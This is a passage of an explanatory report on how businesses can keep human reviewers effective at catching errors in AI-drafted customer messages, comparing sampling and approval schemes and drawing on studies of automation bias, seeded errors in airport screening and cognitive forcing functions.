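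THERP's values for d never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them for over 40 years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate d from students' mistakes on a reactor simulator, and their estimates for eight pairs of tasks ranged from 20% to 100%. The two pairs at 100% were also the only two that matched on all six features they recorded, such as the part of the display and the type of task. Those two estimates rest on a total of three double failures, and the students were carrying out different steps, not checking the same thing twice. But two checks of the same sentence in the same template for the same purpose are about as similar as two tasks can be, so a company should not assume that d is low.

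When the reviewer has many chances to catch an error, it matters more whether she can recognise it at all. Suppose her 35% catch rate is an average, and she catches half of all kinds of error 70% of the time and never catches the other half. Under per-message approval, 130 faulty messages still escape each month, so the total doesn't show that she always misses some kinds of error. But if a template contains an error, there is a 50% chance that she will never find it, however many letters she reads. The sample of 855 messages, which was supposed to give a 95% chance of recording a particular error present in 1% of messages, gives about 50%.

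Reviewers who read only sent messages can't find the ones that should have been sent but weren't. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books. This check cannot reveal debts the company never recorded. Similarly, a reviewer who samples the shop's refund letters won't discover that 40 customers should have received one and did not.

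### Which scheme finds which error

The table compares the schemes at a 35% catch rate, assuming independent readings and a refund template that produces 1,000 letters a month. Reading a message takes half a minute, except for flagged drafts, which take three minutes.

| Scheme | Template wrong from the start | Template made wrong by a later policy change | Errors in one message only | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
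| First-use approval | 35% chance, before any letter goes out | Never | Never | Up to an hour per template |
| Per-message approval | After about 2 wrong letters | After about 2 wrong letters | 35%, before sending | 83 hours a month |
| Sampling 50 sent messages a week | After about 132 wrong letters, or 4 days | After about 132 wrong letters, or 4 days | Under 1%, after sending | 2 hours a month |
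| Dodge's plan, while reading 1 draft in 20 | After about 56 wrong letters, or 2 days | After about 56 wrong letters, or 2 days | 3% over a full cycle, before sending | 8 hours a month |
| Strict automated check, person reads flagged drafts | Within a few letters, if the check has the right policy | Within a few letters, if the check has the new policy | 28%, before sending | 33 hours a month |

Of these schemes, only per-message approval stops even a third of the one-off errors, and it requires about 40 times as much reading as the weekly sample. The sample gives most of the same protection against repeated errors with very little work, provided the shop can tolerate 132 wrong letters and write to the people who received them.

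First-use approval and sampling complement each other because they catch errors at different times. The approver can catch an error before any customer receives the letter, but has only one chance to do so. The reviewer who samples sees letters only after customers have them, but has a new chance to catch the error every week, including after the policy changes. Over three months, a refund template with a wrong deadline would produce an average of 1,950 wrong letters with first-use approval alone, about 132 with sampling alone and about 86 with both.

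Sampling therefore provides most of the protection for a frequently used template. Approval matters more when a single wrong message could do serious harm, or when the shop rarely uses the template. If one message in 1,000 uses the template, reviewers will need more than a year of weekly samples to find the error, and the shop may have retired the template by then.

The figure of 86 also depends on the approver and the later reviewer missing different errors. If the same person does both jobs from the same out-of-date policy document, the second check adds almost nothing, and the chance that all 3,000 letters go out wrong could still be 65%.

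## What keeps reviewers effective

If the shop's reviewers caught 70% of faulty drafts instead of 35%, the number getting past per-message approval would fall from 130 a month to 60. Companies try to raise the catch rate by changing what happens when reviewers miss something, what they know about the AI's mistakes, how drafts appear on screen and how long reviewers work without a break. Only a few experiments have tested such measures on AI-written text. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators, airport security and a simulated spacecraft, so it is a better guide to which measures are worth trying than to how much they would help a support team.

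### Making reviewers answer for their approvals

Reviewers who may have to justify an approval have a reason to find mistakes before their manager does. Le and Kunz tested this idea in six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of whom worked in retail. Participants played an employee, read background facts, and decided what to do with text or a schedule that an AI system had supposedly produced from those facts.

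In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two were accurate. A third listed the shop's hours as 24/7, although it closed every evening, and the fourth advertised free shipping on all orders, although the offer applied only above $50. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

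The planted errors in the other experiments were equally ordinary:

- a summary of customer feedback, which the retail workers reviewed, reported praise for colour options that no customer had mentioned;
- a car dealer's promotional email extended an online-only offer to the showroom;
- a refund report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger;
- a clinic's schedule left out a break that the doctor had asked for;
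- a warranty letter blamed the customer's home power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect inside the television.

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, by 0.14 to 0.32 points for each one-point drop in felt accountability. In the three experiments that analysed decisions to accept or reject the text, each extra point of complacency was associated with 40 to 75% higher odds of accepting false text.

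This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because people rated their own complacency and the ratings don't record what they checked. In the experiments with the posts, the feedback summary and the car dealer's email, accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted false text. It was linked to acceptance only through the complacency ratings, where a one-point drop in felt accountability raised the odds of acceptance by only about 10 to 17%. For the free-shipping post, the direct estimate was in the opposite direction and twice as large as the indirect one, though it could easily be due to chance. The analysis also relies on how accountable people said they felt, not on which instructions they received. A conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully regardless of what her manager tells her.

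Research on automation is similarly split on whether accountability helps. In a university thesis, Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that it improves performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors. Telling reviewers that they are accountable may therefore help less than the results for those pilots would suggest.

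Le and Kunz's other results indicate where accountability might matter most. The refund experiment varied how complicated the procedure was and how much other urgent work participants supposedly had. Low accountability clearly went with more complacency only when the procedure was complicated and the workload heavy. In the clinic experiment, some participants believed they were on a team that an error could disrupt, while others believed they worked alone and an error would hardly matter. Team members had more reason to check, but they were the only group in which complacent people were less willing to do so. The researchers' explanation is that people who share a task assume somebody else will check.

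In the warranty experiment, some participants expected their manager to judge them on whether they followed the procedure, and others on results such as customer satisfaction. More complacent participants were more inclined to trust a false output, but only when they expected to be judged on procedure. Expecting to be judged on results did not by itself significantly change how inclined participants were to trust a false output.

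Sending each justified complaint back to the agent who approved the message has some appeal, because agents may otherwise never hear about the errors they approve. This takes a few minutes per complaint, while having a manager reread every draft would double the reading.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error that a company places in the review queue to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The company removes it before anything is sent. Airports have long used a similar technique called threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

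Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

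However, the planted images were easier to catch. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted images. A company can therefore use seeded errors to compare reviewers or track changes from year to year, but the results may overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

### Working out a catch rate

Suppose the shop plants 100 errors among a month's drafts and its reviewers stop 60 of them:

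catch rate = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

95% range ≈ 60% ± 1.96 × 4.9 ≈ 50% to 70%

If the reviewers also stopped 120 drafts with genuine faults, the best estimate is that there were 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 such drafts, so 80 reached customers. With the ends of the range, the number that reached customers could be from about 50 to 120.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors but only 45% of the real ones, there were about 267 faulty drafts and reviewers missed about 147 of them, which is above the upper end of the range.

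The estimate is much rougher for individual reviewers. If five people share the work, each sees about 20 planted errors, and one who catches 12 could have a true catch rate of anywhere from about 40% to 80%. At the airport, screeners had to see an average of 125 planted images each before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching 80% took 214 images each, and Buser and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum before a score has consequences for anyone. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends pooling data and using a large, representative set of planted threats. The shop should therefore pool its results across the team and not discipline an agent over one bad month.

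### Keeping planted errors realistic and away from customers

Over the four years, the airport's test became worse at distinguishing between screeners, because more of them scored near the top as the average catch rate approached and passed 90%. They may have become better at the job or come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when scores get that high.

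Some planted images also look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may undermine the method. A shop's best source of seeded errors is probably its own record of real ones, such as a refund amount with one wrong digit or a reply that did not mention a return fee.

Seeding errors also makes faults more common in the queue, which should counteract the prevalence effect. If 2% of drafts are faulty, 100 planted errors among 10,000 drafts raise the share to about 3%. If only 0.1% are faulty, they raise it to 1.1%. Reviewers would see fewer long runs of sound drafts, and immediate feedback would remind them that they miss things. Airports use planted images partly for this reason. But Buser and colleagues had no comparison group of screeners who never saw planted images, so they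 could not tell whether the images help screeners find real weapons.

The shop has to make sure that no customer receives a planted error, even if the reviewer approves it. One way to do this is as follows:

1. The software holds back a real draft, makes a copy, and puts the error in the copy with a hidden label.
2. The copy appears in the reviewer's queue like any other draft. For a labelled draft, the "send" button only records her decision.
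3. Once she decides, the software tells her about the planted error, deletes the copy and puts the original in the queue. She reviews it properly, because it may have a fault of its own. Airport screeners likewise have to inspect the bag again without the planted image.
4. As a backstop, the system that sends messages refuses anything with the hidden label.
5. At the end of the day, someone checks that the number of copies deleted matches the number planted.

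In live chat, holding back the original message would keep the customer waiting, so the shop can instead plant errors in copies of sent messages that it is sampling for review. This measures how well reviewers catch errors in samples, which may differ from how well they catch them under time pressure.

Reading 100 extra drafts takes less than an hour a month, although preparing realistic errors takes longer. Reviewers may also come to see every error as a test. Buser and colleagues caution that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image is present, and they consider covert tests a necessary addition. A shop could run a covert test by having a colleague pose as a customer with an unusual refund request.

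### Letting reviewers see the AI fail

Telling people that a system makes mistakes seems to help less than letting them experience one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the students heard during training that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults, two out of ten.

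When the aid first failed to raise an alarm in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced them. By the next missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared (22% against 18%), presumably because the first group had now experienced a real failure too.

The training did not help when the aid failed in a different way, by giving a wrong diagnosis. In that case, 74% of the students followed it, with about the same share in both groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look harder for missed alarms. A reviewer who has practised on invented delivery dates may therefore become no better at noticing that a reply leaves out a condition. Her training should include each kind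 of error the company worries about.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Only 4.5% of those who had seen the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The sessions lasted two hours at most, so it is uncertain whether one bad experience would keep a support agent careful for months.

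Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and five of those eleven had opened all the information that contradicted it. Four of the five apparently looked at it without properly taking it in. A shop that logs whether a reviewer opened the order record will therefore count some careless approvals as careful ones.

Teaching reviewers about the mistakes people make with automated aids may help too. In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students flew the simulated flights alone or in pairs, with an aid that made six recommendations the instruments contradicted. Students told that they could check the aid's recommendations followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The average fell to 2.59 among students who were also taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids and what errors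 result. None of the instructions reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid did not alert them.

Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every recommendation shown to half of the participants, but this had no effect. So a banner asking reviewers to check each draft carefully is unlikely to help much.

Even with the best of these instructions, students followed more than two in five of the wrong recommendations. This fits the more pessimistic conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But training takes little time. A support team could spend an hour reviewing 20 old drafts with real errors, see what each person missed, and repeat the exercise when a new model starts making different mistakes.

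### Deciding before the draft appears

A reviewer who has already worked out what the reply should contain can compare the draft with her own answer. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they accept a computer's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

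Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or press a button before they saw the suggestion. A comparison group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
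| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no good evidence here that deciding first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people made slightly worse use of the AI when it was right. Based on the averages in the table, they seem to have correctly answered about 67% of the questions the AI got right with a forcing step and 72% without one. When a quarter of the suggestions are wrong, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. If only 2% of drafts are faulty, the loss could easily outweigh the gain, leaving fewer correct decisions overall. The loss may still be worth accepting when a missed error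 does far more harm than an unnecessary edit, as with a drug dose.

A 30-second wait before each of 10,000 drafts would also add 83 hours a month, as much time as the shop spends reading them. Limiting the wait to the 1,000 refund messages would reduce that to about eight hours. Forcing steps seem to affect goodwill less. Participants rated the system with these steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but their trust in it and desire to use it were not significantly lower. Those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between review screens.

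For a refund request, the reviewer could first see only the customer's message and the order record, and choose "refund", "refuse" or "ask for more information". The software would then show her the draft and alert her if it differed from her choice. This should particularly help her catch omissions, because she would have thought about what the customer needed before reading a fluent reply. Nobody seems to have tested this on customer messages.

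The closest test with AI-written text is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some about both. The others answered no questions.

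The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds seemed to be ineffective or even harmful, which is a reason to be careful about combining measures. A support reviewer checking a reply about a refund might be asked, "What does this reply assume about when the customer bought the kettle?" If her answer is "less than 30 days ago", she knows to look up the purchase date.

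### Making facts quicker to check

Extra review steps take time, but a better screen can save time. If a draft promises $40, the screen could show the amount from the payment log beside that sentence, so the reviewer doesn't have to open another program. In Lijo's model of how long a reviewer should check, this helps by reducing κ, the average time it takes to find an error.

In the earlier email example, an error takes one minute to find, two to repair, and half an hour to deal with if it gets out. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 3.6% of drafts are faulty, so at a fault rate of 2% the reviewer should not read them at all. If putting the records beside each claim cut the search to 15 seconds, that threshold would fall to 0.25 ÷ 28, or about 0.9%. The reviewer should then spend about 12 seconds on each draft, which would catch 55% of the faults and reduce the escape rate from 2% to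 0.9%. The 15-second figure is invented, but it illustrates how a change to the screen can make review worthwhile without asking anyone to be more careful.

Giving reviewers sources does not guarantee that they will check them. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, notes that explanations and citations can give readers much more to review. It also cites a study in which even experts over-trusted incorrect AI answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Ghosh and colleagues describe similar earlier research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

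How the source is shown to the reviewer probably matters. A link to a 20-page returns policy makes the draft look authoritative but leaves her to find the right paragraph. If the sentence "Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery" appears next to the draft's "60 days", she can see the conflict immediately. The software should select that sentence from the current policy rather than leave the choice to the model, because a model that misread the policy might also pick the wrong passage.

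Showing the AI's confidence is less promising. In one version of the meal experiment, participants saw a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

Highlighting can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. If a letter has 80 words of approved template and 15 that the model wrote, the software can mark the 15 so the reviewer starts there. She may then ignore the other 80, including a deadline that went out of date last week. A company that highlights changes should still have someone read each template in full from time to time.

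### Shorter sessions

If reviewers get worse during a session, the simplest remedy is to shorten it. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport checkpoint screeners' detection of planted images declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually rotated between the X-ray screen and other checkpoint jobs about every 20 minutes. This was standard practice, not an experiment, so it does not show what effect the rotation had.

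A reviewer who spends half a minute on each draft can read 40 drafts in 20 minutes. A shop with 10,000 drafts a month would need 250 sessions of that length, and if each change of task took two minutes, the changes would take about eight hours a month. Reading every draft a second time would take much longer. But drafts wait for the reviewer, so a 20-minute limit borrowed from airports could easily be too strict.

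The shop can find a suitable limit on session length by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch early and late in a session. If reviewers caught 60% of 200 errors seeded in the first 20 minutes and 45% of 200 seeded after an hour, the 15-point difference would be too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval about 5 to 25 points). The software should seed errors at random times. Otherwise the late ones may fall in the busiest part of the day, and the shop will not know whether tiredness or workload caused the drop.

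It would be better to close the review queue between sessions than to leave drafts waiting while the reviewer answers phones, because people in the flight experiments showed complacency when they had several tasks at once.

### A second reader

A second reader may not catch many of the errors that the first one misses. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students did not miss significantly fewer events than students who worked alone, and they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations. In each pair, one student flew the simulation while the other helped to watch for events and did multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If a lone student misses about that many and a partner's misses are independent, a pair should miss only about 0.6.

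The partners' arithmetic may explain some of this, and so may social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when other people share the task. In an earlier experiment that Skitka describes, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone.

Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, which carries the risk Deming saw in double inspection. If the second nurse hears the first one's calculation before doing her own, she may also confirm that answer instead of checking the dose. A customer-service team can hide the first reader's verdict and edits from the second, and record each reader's misses separately.

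Independent readings can also be used to estimate the catch rate without seeding errors. Suppose two agents separately read the shop's 1,000 monthly refund messages, each finds 66 faults, and 44 of those are the same. Each agent found 44 of the other's 66 faults, which suggests a catch rate of about 67% and a total of 66 × 66 ÷ 44 = 99 faults, of which the two together missed 11. But if neither agent knows about a policy change, both will miss the resulting errors and the estimated catch rate will be too high. Seeded errors avoid this problem if the person who plants them knows about the change.

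Reading the refund messages a second time takes about eight hours a month. Rotating reviewers between products or teams takes less time and might bring in someone who notices what the usual reviewer no longer sees. But an agent who has just moved from deliveries to refunds knows less about refunds, and evidence from radiology and clinical notes suggests that inexperienced reviewers miss more.

### What banks are told to do

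Some companies are receiving advice that goes well beyond the evidence. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that Leigh Coney, a consultant who has written about automation complacency, recommends planting errors and sharing the results anonymously, rotating reviews between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes in the checking, auditing what reviewers missed, and occasionally bringing in outside experts.

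The advice is sensible, but the article does not mention a trial of any of it. Planted errors have the best support, because the airport data show that they can measure detection, and the weekly sceptic has the least. An agent in that role might read more critically, but her colleagues might relax because they know someone else is looking, as in Le and Kunz's shared task. A bank could test this by planting the same kinds of errors in weeks with and without a sceptic.

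Coney also recommends that reviewers rate their confidence before and after they check the AI's work. High confidence with low accuracy would then be a warning of complacency. This also requires seeded errors or an audit to measure accuracy, because confidence alone reveals little, as Shaw and Nave's puzzles showed.

Banks seem to recognise the problem. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. The most common answer was reviewers deferring to the AI (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%).

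Patrick Hall of George Washington University points out in the same article that thorough checking can take more time than the AI saves. In his example, an AI system prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. Customer messages are much shorter, but the same comparison applies. If an agent can write a refund reply in two minutes, and using the AI's draft takes half a minute of waiting, half a minute of reading and another minute for a second reader, the shop saves no staff time.
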